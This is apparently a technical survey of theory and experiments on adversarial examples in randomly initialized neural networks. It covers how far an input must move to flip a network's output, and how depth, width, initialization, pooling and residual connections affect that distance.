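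With the input scaled to length √d, a move of length about √(ln d) changes the inputs to each layer by a vector of similar length. Each clearly active neuron that switches off uses up a fixed amount of that vector's squared length, so only about ln d of them can switch off, a negligible share of a layer much wider than ln d. The gradient therefore stays at least c^t long throughout the region. Following it for a distance of √(ln d)/c^t changes the output by at least √(ln d), which is enough to flip the sign.

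This argument does not show that the gradient keeps its direction, so it needs gradient flow rather than one straight step. The assumption about widths is also restrictive, since many networks have hidden layers wider than their input or of equal width. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the result holds without this assumption, and that a similar result holds for convolutional networks.

Because the theorem applies to any fixed input, it also applies to most inputs from any distribution. The theorems that rest on assumptions about the data apply to every classifier. Daniely and Schacham argue that cases where some classifier is robust are more interesting, because people solve the same tasks without being fooled.

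Daniely and Schacham's work grew out of a proof by Shamir and colleagues that changing a few coordinates is enough to fool a ReLU network, but that proof does not limit how far each coordinate moves. Daniely and Schacham illustrate the problem with a linear classifier whose weights are at most 1/√d in size and whose output is at least 1, on inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1. At d = 3,072, an attacker who may change only ten coordinates has to move at least one of them by more than 5.5, although two valid values of a coordinate can differ by at most 2.

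In a small experiment, they also trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They rescaled the digits to length √784 = 28, so that ‖x‖₂/√d = 1. Gradient descent from 1,000 examples found an adversarial example a few units away for most of them. This distance agrees with the MNIST measurements of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and is again several times the first-order distance for random networks. The theorem does not cover these networks, because they are trained and their hidden layers do not shrink.

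### One step in a two-layer network

Bubeck and colleagues replaced gradient flow with a single step, for networks with one hidden layer of k neurons. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_j a_j ψ(w_j·x),

where ψ is the activation function, the output signs a_j are +1 or −1 at random, and the entries of w_j are normal with variance 1/d. The input has length √d. The output and the length of the gradient are then both of order one, whatever d and k are.

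For smooth activation functions, the proof depends on how large the second derivatives of f are. In a fixed direction, the second derivative is typically of order 1/d, because the neurons' contributions have random signs. The number of distinct directions an attacker can choose from grows exponentially with d, which raises the largest second derivative to about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. A move of length r therefore changes the gradient by at most about r/√d. This is small when r is much less than √d, and a flip needs only a move of order one. So f is nearly linear around x over distances long enough to flip its sign, although it may be complicated over much longer distances, comparable to the length of the input.

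The theorem for smooth activations allows any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d, as long as the network has at least a constant number of neurons, which depends on the permitted probability of failure.

ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so Bubeck and colleagues count the neurons that switch on or off. At d = 3,072, a step of length 1 that is nearly perpendicular to x, as a gradient step typically is, turns the input by about 1/55 radians. A random neuron switches with a probability equal to this angle divided by π, or about 0.6%. The switched neurons contribute to the gradient with random signs, so the gradient changes by about √0.006 ≈ 0.08, compared with its length of √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. For a direction chosen independently of the weights, the change is therefore about 11% of the gradient's length, and the linear approximation is already good.

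However, the gradient direction depends on the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change for all directions at once. They check a fine grid of possible steps, then show that the change varies little between neighbouring grid points. This is harder to show for ReLU, because an arbitrarily small move can switch a neuron on or off. They prove that at most about 4d neurons can switch near any one grid point, which has a negligible effect only if k is much larger than d.

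The ReLU theorem therefore requires k to be at least a constant times d(log d)² and less than roughly exp(d^0.24). Even if all the constants were one, no width would satisfy both of its exact conditions until d exceeded two million. The theorem describes how networks behave as d grows, and does not directly apply to networks for 32 by 32 images. Together with Daniely and Schacham's result, it still left widths close to d uncovered.

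Their experiments suggest that the behaviour starts at much smaller sizes. They drew 100 random networks for each combination of d, k and depth, and tried 100 random inputs on each. With one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped every sign once d and k were above 50, and the average step size needed hardly changed with either. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, but needed larger d and k before every sign flipped. The search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient. With one hidden layer, that is a length of about 14, twice the length of an input with d = 50, so the success rate at the smallest sizes doesn't show that the perturbations were small. The nearly constant average step size at large d is better evidence of small perturbations.

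The ReLU result also holds for steps along Σ_j a_j w_j, which does not depend on x. A single direction can thus flip the network's output on most inputs, with its sign chosen according to the current output. About half the neurons are active at any given x, so the slope in this direction is about 0.5, compared with 0.71 along the gradient. The attacker therefore needs a step about 1.4 times as long.

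### Several layers and their bottlenecks

Bartlett and colleagues extended the single-step result to any fixed number ℓ of hidden layers. Their Theorem 1.1 concerns fully connected ReLU networks with normal weights of variance 1/fan-in. The smallest of d and the layer widths must be at least

c₁ (log d_max)^(c₂) log(1/δ),

where d_max is the largest of them and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, a step along the gradient then flips the sign and makes the new output at least as large in absolute value as the old one. The length of the step is at most c₃ √(log(1/δ)/d) times the length of the input. This covers widths close to d, and it allows layers to grow and shrink in any order as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another.

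To show that the gradient barely changes between x and a nearby point y, the proofs split the change into one term for each hidden layer. The term for layer j contains the difference between that layer's on-off states at x and at y, and uses the states at y for the layers below and the states at x for the layers above. Each term is small if few neurons switch in its layer, or if the effects of the switched neurons largely cancel.

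As in the two-layer case, the bounds have to hold for every y in a ball around x, and the number of grid points needed to cover the ball grows exponentially with its dimension. Bottleneck layers limit the size of these grids. If a layer has 100 neurons, the image of the ball at that layer has at most 100 dimensions, however many inputs the network has. The proof builds a new grid at each layer narrower than all the earlier ones. It uses the counting argument of Daniely and Schacham if layer j is not much wider than the most recent bottleneck, and a version of the argument by Bubeck and colleagues if it is much wider.

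Narrow layers do not affect the first-order distance, but they make it a less reliable estimate. In a layer of ten neurons, one neuron switching on or off can change a large part of the gradient. The proof therefore guarantees near-linearity only within a radius proportional to the square root of the smallest width, divided by a large power of a logarithm.

The constants are far from practical. The proof assumes that the smallest width exceeds (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ). Even with one hidden layer, C = 1 and d_max = 3,072, this is more than 10²⁰⁰. The constant c₃ grows exponentially with depth because the proof bounds the output and the gradient separately, and the errors in the two bounds multiply. The exact first-order distance contains no such factor. Bartlett and colleagues show that some limit on depth is still necessary, using very deep networks whose output is almost constant.

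### Unlimited width and other activation functions

The upper limits on width left open whether exponentially wide networks might be more robust. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* rules this out by proving that, in fully connected networks of fixed depth, a single gradient step flips the output's sign with probability approaching one as d and all the widths go to infinity, at any rates. The step length must grow with d, but can do so arbitrarily slowly. The activation function must be continuous and non-constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows at most polynomially.

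The earlier proofs controlled the gradient in every direction around x, while this one deals only with the line along which the attacker moves. This line is hard to analyze because its direction depends on the same weights as the function. In a two-layer network, however, the states of the hidden neurons at x depend on the first-layer weight matrix W only through the product Wx. The part of W that acts at right angles to x is independent of those states, so one can treat it as freshly drawn. This independence also shows that for other activation functions the gradient direction is nearly uniform, apart from a small component along x.

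The same method gives the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step. In the limit, subtracting s times the gradient from an input with a positive output lowers the output by s · E[ψ′(g)²], where g is standard normal. For ReLU, the expectation is 1/2 and the output has standard deviation √(1/2). A step with s = 2 then has length about 1.4 and flips the sign with probability 84%. The first-order distance gives the same probability.

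For activation functions with bounded slope, the paper also gives an explicit bound on the probability of failure in two-layer networks. Some terms in the bound shrink only with the fourth root of d and of the width. For small images with d = 3,072, the fourth root of d is about 7, so the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

With activation functions other than ReLU, the scale of the input can matter. If ψ(t) = max(t − 1, 0) and the input is much shorter than √d, almost no neuron receives a sum above one. The output is then nearly flat, so a small perturbation has almost no effect.

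### Convolutional networks

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, returned to the conjecture about convolutional networks with an argument that does not use gradients. Suppose the input has n positions with c channels each, so d = cn. If the first layer is convolutional with normal weights, applying the same rotation to the channel vector at every position does not change the distribution of the random network. Drawing a random network for a fixed input is therefore equivalent to fixing the network and rotating the input at random.

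In high dimensions, almost all points lie close to any set that contains a non-negligible share of the possible rotated inputs. If the network's output is positive on one such set and negative on another, almost every input is close to both. For activation functions with ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), each sign occurs on half of the rotated inputs, because reversing the input reverses the output. The theorem then holds for any depth and any layers after the first, as long as c is even and those layers all use such activations. For ReLU, Daniely proves that each sign occurs often enough in networks of fixed depth with enough channels in every layer, and adds no upper limit on the width.

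The guaranteed distance is of order ‖x‖₂/√c for any input. It improves to ‖x‖₂/√d for an input with unrelated values at different positions, if c is at least n. The result is therefore of little use for ordinary colour images, which have only three channels. With c = 3, the distance in the bound is larger than the norm of the image. The proof also gives no method for finding the perturbation.

### How close can the nearest flip be?

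All these theorems give upper limits on the distance to a flip, so they do not exclude a much shorter perturbation in some direction other than the gradient. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a lower limit that grows at the same rate. With high probability, a perturbation that changes the sign must have an ℓp norm at least about 1/√d times the input's, up to logarithmic factors, for every p ≥ 1. For inputs with coordinates of order one, the minimum ℓ2 distance is thus roughly constant, and the minimum ℓ∞ distance shrinks as 1/√d.

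The result applies in the limit of infinite width, where the outputs of a random network at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. It covers networks with random biases and convolutional layers, fully connected layers, pooling and residual connections. The proof compares the output at x with the most that the random function is likely to vary within a small ball around x. The output can flip only if its value at x is smaller in magnitude than this variation. The variation grows in proportion to the radius of the ball, so the bound on the probability of a flip does too.

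The constants are again loose. For a fully connected network at d = 3,072 with ‖x‖₂ = √d, the theorem guarantees with 90% probability that no perturbation of ℓ2 norm up to 0.0008 flips the output. The first-order distance exceeds 0.13 with the same probability, so the guaranteed distance is about 160 times too small if the linear approximation is accurate. For convolutional networks, the bound also weakens if the last layer before the output has many fewer positions than the input.

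For very wide fully connected ReLU networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues' comparison of the gradient at a fixed input with the largest gradient at any input gives a sharper bound. The largest gradient limits how fast the output can change, so the distance to a flip is at least |f(x)| divided by that gradient's length. The true distance can therefore be shorter than the first-order distance by at most their factor of √(ln(eL)), up to a constant.

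De Palma and colleagues also consider moving the input in a direction fixed in advance. At d = 3,072, a fully connected network's output keeps the same sign over a distance of 3.4 in any such direction with at least 90% probability. In general, a flip becomes likely only after the input has moved a fixed fraction of its length. Deep random networks, like linear classifiers, are therefore more vulnerable to attacks than to random noise.

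### Tests on random and trained networks

De Palma and colleagues tested the predicted rates on random residual networks with three blocks and no global average pooling. For each input size, they drew 200 networks and attacked each on ten images with random pixel values. When the number of input coordinates d was about 100 or more, the median distance to the adversarial examples grew as √d in the ℓ1 norm, stayed constant in the ℓ2 norm and shrank as 1/√d in the ℓ∞ norm.

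They then trained networks with the same architecture to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and to separate airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from the other five classes in CIFAR-10. All the networks reached more than 98% accuracy on their training images.

On MNIST, training hardly changed the median ℓ1 distance for real digits but reduced it for images of random pixels. On CIFAR-10, training reduced the distance by about a factor of three for both real and random images. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the uniform backgrounds and similar layout of MNIST digits make it easier to place them far from a decision boundary. They also point to overfitting on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 16.3 percentage points higher on training images than on test images. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

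The proportion of images with an adversarial example within a given distance also rose roughly linearly with that distance, as the theory for random networks predicts. For real images, this relationship did not hold at the shortest and longest distances. The networks classified most real images with high confidence, so few lay very close to a boundary.

De Palma and colleagues conjecture that their guarantee extends to trained networks if the training labels look typical of those a random network would produce. Some condition like this is necessary, because a network that memorizes two nearly identical images with different labels must have a boundary between them. Their experiment only partly supports the conjecture. Training changed the distances by a modest factor, but they tested only one image size per dataset, so it remains open whether the 1/√d rate still holds after training.

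## What depth does under LeCun and He initialization, and in very deep networks

The proofs that a gradient step flips the sign of a random network's output assume a fixed number of layers, and most of their constants grow quickly with that number. They therefore leave open whether deeper networks are more or less sensitive to small perturbations. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that depth improves robustness under LeCun initialization and harms it under He initialization. But the two schemes differ only by a factor of √2 in each weight, which doesn't change any decision of an untrained ReLU network without biases. Their argument is about the size of the gradient, which is a poor guide to how depth affects the distance an input must move to flip the output's sign.

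### A measure based on random steps

Zhu and colleagues study fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The networks have L layers of weights, m neurons in each hidden layer and o outputs, and every input has length one. To measure sensitivity, they draw a point x̂ uniformly from the ball of radius ε around x and average the first-order change in the outputs:

P(f, ε) = E ‖J(x)(x̂ − x)‖₂.

The rows of the matrix J(x) are the input gradients of the logits. The average runs over the inputs, the random points and the initial weights. The paper calls P "perturbation stability", although a larger value means a less stable network. Zhu and colleagues prefer an average to the Lipschitz constant (the steepest slope anywhere) because the Lipschitz constant describes only the worst case.

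As with linear classifiers, however, an attack changes a logit about √d times as much as a random step of the same length, or 28 times as much for MNIST digits (d = 784). This ratio does not depend on depth, so P can still show whether gradients grow or shrink as layers are added. But P is misleading when comparing input dimensions, because it falls as 1/√d even when the gradient's length stays the same.

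Theorem 1 of the paper gives the upper bound

P(f, ε)/ε ≲ [√(L³m²β₁²β_L²) · e^(−m/L³) + √(m·o·β₁²β_L²)] · γ^(L−2).

Here β₁ and β_L are the standard deviations of the weights in the first and last layers. The factor γ is the standard deviation in the other layers divided by its He value, √(2/m), and the sign ≲ omits constant factors. The bound is for lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their initial values relative to their size. For three common initializations it becomes:

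| Initialization | Bound on P(f, ε)/ε |
|---|---|
| LeCun | [√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)] · 2^(−(L−2)/2) |
| He | √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) |
| NTK | √(L³m/o) · e^(−m/L³) + 1 |

NTK initialization is named after the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing lazy training. It uses variance 2/m in every layer except the last, which has variance 1/o.

In each bound, the term √(o/d) comes from the gradient before training. Under He initialization, the squared length of a logit gradient averages 2 at any depth, so a random step of length ε changes the vector of o outputs by about ε√(2o/d). The other term bounds how far training can move the gradient from its initial value, and is based on earlier results by Allen-Zhu and colleagues about networks whose weights change only slightly.

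Under He initialization, only the training term depends on depth, and its size depends strongly on width. For a network with ten layers, 784 inputs and ten outputs, ignoring constants, the training term is about 13 at width 1,024 and about 0.00001 at width 16,384, while the depth-free term is 0.11 at both widths. The training term is the larger of the two up to a width of about 6,700. Even taken at face value, then, the theorem implies that depth can hurt under He initialization only in networks that are not very wide for their depth.

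The exponential factor e^(−m/L³) also rests on a doubtful step. The proof bounds the probability that training changes the gradient by more than a given amount, then integrates this bound over all amounts from zero upwards. But under He initialization, the derivation of the bound covers only changes larger than roughly √(m/d). Smaller changes could contribute as much as roughly √(m/d) to the average, which is 4.6 at width 16,384 and grows with width. Unless someone repairs this step, the theorem does not establish that the training term vanishes in wide networks.

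### Earlier bounds that grow with depth

Two papers from 2021 had reached more pessimistic conclusions about both depth and width. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, mainly studied which shapes of residual network become most robust when one trains them on attacked images. They found that, for a fixed number of parameters, there may be a best combination of depth and width. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do wider neural networks really help adversarial robustness?*, questioned the benefit of width. Zhu and colleagues restate both papers' theoretical bounds in terms of P(f, ε)/ε, for NTK initialization and networks much wider than their input:

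- Huang and colleagues: 2^((3L−5)/2) · √m, which grows exponentially with depth
- Wu and colleagues: L² · m^(1/3) · √(log m) + √(mL), which grows at most as the square of the depth

The table evaluates the three formulas with ten outputs and all constants set to one.

| Layers | Width | Exponential bound (2021) | Quadratic bound (2021) | Zhu and colleagues' bound (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 362 | 489 | 1.0 |
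| 10 | 1,024 | 185,000 | 2,750 | 116 |
| 10 | 16,384 | 741,000 | 8,320 | 1.0 |

Before training, the root-mean-square version of P(f, ε)/ε is about 1 under NTK initialization at any depth. The large numbers therefore measure how little each proof can rule out after training, and are not evidence that deep networks are that sensitive. Zhu and colleagues add that the quadratic bound reduces to √(mL) because its proof requires m/(log m)⁶ ≥ L¹². Even a two-layer network would need about two trillion neurons to meet this condition.

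### What happened on MNIST

Since these results are upper bounds, experiments are better evidence of what depth does. Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), using 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers and eleven widths from 16 to 16,384. P rose with depth under He initialization and fell with depth under LeCun initialization, as their bounds suggest. NTK initialization gave similar curves to He initialization, except at two layers. Under He initialization, P varied more with depth in convolutional networks than in fully connected ones.

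At every depth, P rose and then fell as the networks became wider. The bound has the same shape because √m grows while e^(−m/L³) shrinks. Ignoring constants, the training term peaks at a width of L³/2, which is 500 for ten layers and 4 for two layers. The smallest width in the experiment was well above 4, but P still rose before falling in the two-layer networks, so the bound matches the results qualitatively at best.

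The rise under He initialization must come from training. Before training, each extra hidden layer multiplies the length of J(x)(x̂ − x) by an independent random factor whose mean square is one. The mean of such a factor is at most one, so adding layers cannot raise P in an untrained network and may lower it slightly. Training must therefore have increased the gradients of deeper networks more than those of shallow ones, or reduced them less.

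The explanation is simpler for LeCun initialization, because the gradients already shrink with depth before training. But the logits shrink too, so it is hard to interpret the result as a gain in robustness.

### Why LeCun and He networks make the same decisions

Dividing every He weight by √2 gives LeCun weights. In an L-layer network, this shrinks the outputs and gradients by a factor of 2^(L/2) and leaves every decision unchanged. The factor is 2 for two layers and 32 for ten, so going from two layers to ten shrinks the LeCun gradient 16-fold. The LeCun bound includes this reduction as the factor 2^(−(L−2)/2).

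Each hidden layer thus halves both the average squared gradient and the average squared output, so the typical first-order distance stays at ‖x‖₂/√d.

Dividing by the size of the output also removes the effect of depth from P. A network without biases satisfies f(x) = J(x)x, so its output is the first-order response to a step equal to x. Before training, the mean squared response depends only on the step's length. A step 1% as long as the input therefore causes a root-mean-square change in the outputs of 1% of their typical size, under all three initializations and at any depth.

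Training can make the two networks behave differently, because they start with logits and gradients of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues point out that this makes deep LeCun networks hard to train, and describe a trade-off between robustness and ease of training. At initialization, however, the LeCun network only has smaller logits and gradients and is no more robust than the He network.

A network that fits its training labels cannot keep that smaller scale. Suppose an input of length one has the label 1 for its correct class, and the network reproduces that label. Since f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, the gradient of that logit has length at least one, so a random step of length ε changes the logit by at least about 0.8ε/√d on average. For very wide networks, the LeCun bound falls exponentially with depth and eventually drops below this value, whatever the omitted constants are. A deep LeCun network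 that still satisfies the bound therefore has outputs too small to fit such labels, and if it does fit them, its weights have moved too far for the theorem to apply.

The MNIST networks used the cross-entropy loss, which sets no fixed target for the logits, so some of the deeper LeCun networks may simply have finished training with smaller logits. Testing whether depth helped them would require dividing the change in the logits by the gap between the two largest logits, or measuring how far an input must move before its predicted class changes.

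### How gradient sizes spread out with depth

Under He initialization, depth does not change the average squared gradient, but Hanin showed that the spread around that average grows with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. Following a logit gradient backwards from the output shows why.

Suppose that all weights are normally distributed. A hidden layer of n neurons then multiplies the squared length of the gradient by

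(2/n) · (s₁z₁² + … + s_n z_n²),

where each z_i is a standard normal variable and each s_i is 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on whether the neuron is active. The mean of s_i z_i² is 1/2, so the factor averages one. The mean of its square, s_i z_i⁴, is 3/2, so each term has variance 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4, and the whole factor has variance (4/n²) · n · (5/4) = 5/n. The ReLUs account for much of this spread. Without them, the variance would be 2/n.

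Multiplying many independent factors adds their logarithms, and a sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, make this precise for the network's response to a step in a fixed direction. When depth and width grow together, the logarithm of the squared response approaches a normal distribution with variance

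β = 5 · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

and mean −β/2, if one measures the response relative to its average. For weights that are not normal but still symmetric, β has only a small extra term from the first layer. The ReLU factors are the same for a logit gradient, so the approximation carries over. It gives the following values:

| Hidden layers | Width | β | Median squared gradient, relative to the average | Middle 68% of networks | Networks above the average |
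|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.78 to 1.22 | 46% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.38 to 1.58 | 36% |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.009 to 0.77 | 13% |

With 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons, the typical squared gradient is thus about a twelfth of the average. Widening every layer to 10,000 neurons would return β to 0.05. The gap between the typical and average squared gradient therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, finds that this ratio acts as an effective depth for a much wider class of activation functions, controlling both the fluctuations of single neurons and the correlations between them.

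The result depends on whether width or depth goes to infinity first. The typical gradient shrinks exponentially as depth grows at fixed width, but if the widths go to infinity first, the fluctuations vanish and every network has the average gradient. This shrinkage therefore does not appear in theories of infinitely wide networks.

Hanin's 2018 paper recommends giving all hidden layers the same width, because this minimizes the sum for a fixed number of layers and neurons. Three layers of 100 neurons give 0.03, while layers of 10, 145 and 145 give 0.11, of which the 10-neuron layer contributes 0.10. In the paper's experiment, fully connected networks with a larger sum took longer to reach 20% accuracy on MNIST, averaged over 100 training runs for each architecture. Unstable gradients matter for training because a step size that suits one draw of the weights can be far too large or too small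 for another.

They matter much less for adversarial perturbations, because the output varies in proportion to the gradient. They also don't favour one attack norm over another. With normally distributed first-layer weights, the gradient's direction has the same distribution at every depth, so its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms rise and fall together.

Because of these fluctuations, an experimenter who samples a few dozen deep, narrow networks will probably miss the rare ones with enormous gradients, and may conclude that depth shrinks gradients under He initialization. Someone who samples enough networks to include them will get an unstable average. Comparing medians, or first-order distances, avoids both problems.

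### Two inputs grow alike as they pass through the layers

Depth does not affect the first-order distance, but it strongly affects how accurate the linear approximation is over that distance. In the extreme case, there is no longer a sign change nearby.

The cause is the way ReLU layers treat pairs of inputs. Suppose that two vectors enter a wide layer with random weights at an angle θ. Bartlett and colleagues use a formula from earlier work by Cho and Saul for the angle θ′ between the outputs:

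cos θ′ = (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so the angle between two of them is at most 90°. Two opposite inputs come out at 90°. Two inputs at 90° come out at 71°, and the following layers reduce the angle to 60°, 53° and 47°. The angle is 29° after ten layers, about 5° after 100, and about half a degree after 1,000. Once the angle θ (in radians) is small, each layer reduces it by only about θ²/(3π), so it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/depth.

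The output neuron takes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. With normally distributed weights, it gives two hidden-layer vectors different signs with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. A very wide network with one hidden layer therefore gives two perpendicular inputs different signs 40% of the time. This falls to 16% with ten hidden layers, about 3% with 100, and about 0.3% with 1,000, so a very deep random network gives nearly every input the same sign.

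Theorem 3.1 of Bartlett and colleagues turns this into a statement about all inputs at once. It considers a network with ℓ hidden layers of equal width k, where

ℓ ≥ d³ and (ℓd)²⁰ ≤ k ≤ e^(√ℓ),

and d is sufficiently large. With probability at least 0.9, every pair of inputs x and y on the unit sphere satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C √(log d / d) · |f(x)|

for some constant C. For large d the right-hand side is less than |f(x)|, so f(y) must have the same sign as f(x). Multiplying an input by a positive number does not change the sign either. The network therefore has one sign for every input except zero, and no adversarial example exists at any distance.

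The proof follows a fine grid of points on the sphere through the network. The large width keeps the length of every hidden vector almost exactly constant, so random errors do not hide the slow shrinking of the angles between vectors. By the last hidden layer, all the grid points are within 1/(√ℓ·d) of one another. Because each layer has bounded slope, this extends to the points between them. The output weights then map all these points to nearly the same number, which is unlikely to be close to zero.

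No practical network comes near these conditions. At d = 784, they would require 482 million hidden layers and more than 10²³¹ neurons in each. Even that would not be enough for the proof as written, because with exactly d³ layers its contraction step works only for d above ten billion. The theorem mainly shows that the flipping results need some limit on depth. The angles shrink much faster than the proof requires, so nearly constant outputs should appear at far smaller depths.

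### A steep gradient without a nearby flip

The exact result for the first-order distance holds at any depth, so it also applies to these nearly constant networks. For them, the linear approximation still predicts a sign change at a distance of about ‖x‖₂/√d, although the network has no sign change anywhere near x. This follows from combining the two results, but Bartlett and colleagues do not state it explicitly.

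The gradient of such a network's output points in a uniformly random direction, so it is almost perpendicular to x. If the output were a smooth function of the input's length alone, the gradient would point along x. The gradient's length is typically about √d · |f(x)|/‖x‖₂, far more than the slow growth of the output along x can explain. The output must therefore have steep ripples of very small amplitude, like those of 1 + 0.01 sin(1000t).

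On the unit sphere, the output has a slope of about √d · |f(x)| at x, but Theorem 3.1 limits its total variation to about √(log d / d) · |f(x)|. The slope can therefore persist over a distance of at most a constant times √(log d)/d. The first-order distance, 1/√d, is longer by a factor of √(d/log d), so the gradient at x, though correct, describes the output over too small a region to justify that distance.

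The angle formula also gives a rough idea of when this begins to matter at more ordinary depths. A neuron that is active at x is also active at a second input with probability 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two vectors that enter its layer. In a very wide network, each hidden layer multiplies the alignment between the gradients at the two inputs by about this amount. At d = 3,072, a step of typical first-order length turns the input by about 1°. For a step in a fixed direction, this estimate gives:

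| Hidden layers | Alignment of the gradients before and after the step | Change in the gradient, relative to its length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 11% |
| 10 | 95% | 33% |
| 100 | 59% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 139% |

The first row matches the earlier estimate for two-layer networks. At ten hidden layers, the linear approximation is still useful, which is consistent with the experiments by Bubeck and colleagues on networks with up to six hidden layers. At 100 hidden layers, the gradient after the step is largely different from the gradient before it, and at 1,000 the two are almost unrelated. An attacker would then have to recompute the gradient many times and might never reach a sign change. The approximation remains useful at greater depths for higher-dimensional inputs, because the first-order step turns them by a smaller angle. At d = 150,528 the angle is only 0.15°, and the alignment is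 still about 92% at 100 hidden layers.

This estimate assumes very wide, fully connected networks with random weights and no biases. In 2021, Bartlett and colleagues left open how sensitivity declines between fixed depth and a depth of d³, and whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of shallow random ones. If a deep random network resists small perturbations, it does so because it barely distinguishes its inputs, and training has to undo this before the network can classify anything.

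## Pooling, residual connections, normalization and attention

The 2019 theorems cover networks whose connections all have random weights on the He scale. Most networks in use also contain connections with fixed weights, or steps that rescale signals according to the data. These components can change the size of the input gradient, and some also change how far an input must move to change the network's decision.

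### Average pooling

Average pooling replaces a group of neighbouring values, often a 2 by 2 square, with their mean. For a group of size a, each connection has the fixed weight 1/a, while a random He weight with the same fan-in would have a typical size of √(2/a).

This difference changes the path count. An ordinary neuron contributes 1/fan-in to a path's mean square, which offsets the number of paths. A pooling neuron contributes 1/a², which is smaller by a further factor of a. With n pooling layers, the mean squared derivative of a logit becomes

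E[(∂f_k/∂x_i)²] = 1/(d · a_1 a_2 ⋯ a_n).

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove (Theorem 11) that n average-pooling layers divide the ℓ2 norm of a logit gradient by √(a_1 ⋯ a_n), where a_i is the number of values averaged in each window of the i-th pooling layer. The theorem holds for convolutional, fully connected and pooling layers in any order, as long as the pooled groups do not overlap. For example, five 2 by 2 pooling layers divide this norm by √(4⁵) = 32.

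The result is more approximate than the earlier ones because neurons that feed the same pooling group share their outgoing weights, so those weights can no longer cancel the cross terms between them. The cross terms then vanish only if ReLU activity is independent of the weights, which is not exactly true.

A fixed amount of pooling shrinks the gradient by the same factor at every image size, so the √d growth remains. The growth disappears if the amount of pooling increases with image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that if a network used average pooling alone to reduce each channel to a single value, the derivatives would shrink as 1/d. They conclude that such a network would be completely robust, which is too strong, because vulnerability that does not grow with d can still be large.

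The same argument applies to global average pooling, a more common design in which the network ends by averaging each channel over all remaining positions. On larger images, this layer averages over proportionally more positions, so by Theorem 11 the ℓ1 norm of a logit gradient should not grow with image size at initialization, even if the earlier layers use strides. This is a substantial exception to the claim that architecture hardly matters.

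A smaller gradient reduces vulnerability only if the output does not shrink by the same factor. Suppose a network averages all its inputs and multiplies the mean by one weight. Its first-order distance is √d times the absolute value of the mean. For independent pixel values with mean zero and variance one, the distance is about 1, the same as for a linear neuron without pooling. For an image whose values all equal one, it is √d, or 55 at d = 3,072. Pooling therefore increases the distance to the extent that the pooled values are similar.

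ReLU outputs are never negative, so they do not cancel when averaged. If the sums entering the ReLU are normally distributed and neighbouring sums are not negatively correlated, 2 by 2 average pooling after the ReLU halves the gradient but reduces the typical output by at most 30%. The typical first-order distance then grows by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Part of this gain resembles the effect of extreme depth, since averaging positive values also makes the outputs for different images more alike.

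Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested pooling on CIFAR-10 in networks with six convolutional layers. After every second convolution, they halved the image's height and width by average pooling, by strides or by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group. All the networks ended with global average pooling. The researchers trained 20 networks of each type. The networks reached similar accuracies, and the ones with average pooling were the most robust.

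The gain was smaller than the theorem suggests. With three 2 by 2 average poolings, the gradient should be one eighth as large as with strides. After training, however, the gradients of the average-pooling networks were about ten times as large as predicted, while the strided networks showed no such increase. Training therefore seems to have undone most of the reduction, but the paper does not establish why. The networks also used batch normalization, which the theorem does not cover.

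### Residual connections

A residual block adds its input to its output. In the simplest fully connected version,

y_l = y_{l−1} + W_l φ(y_{l−1}),

where φ is the ReLU and W_l a matrix of random weights. The direct connection has the fixed weight 1, whatever the fan-in, which violates assumption H3. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless expect their analysis to extend to residual networks.

In a wide network with He initialization, each block doubles the mean squared length of the gradient travelling backwards through it. The gradient keeps its old value and gains a random term from W_l, which has the same mean squared length and is uncorrelated with it. The squared length of the output also doubles with each block, so after 50 blocks the output and the input gradient are both about 34 million times longer. *Stable ResNet* (Hayou, Clerico and colleagues, 2020) proves that the output variance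 grows at least this fast, and that the squared derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights also grow exponentially with depth.

Because the typical output and the typical gradient grow together, their ratio stays at ‖x‖₂/√d. Residual connections alone therefore change neither the first-order distance nor its dependence on input dimension. They mainly make the logits very large, which makes the loss gradient even less informative about robustness.

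Hayou and colleagues prevent the explosion by multiplying the random part of each of the L blocks by 1/√L. The squared gradient then grows by a factor of (1 + 1/L)^L, which is less than e ≈ 2.7. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) shows that, with this scaling, it does not matter whether width or depth goes to infinity first, although it does matter in plain networks.

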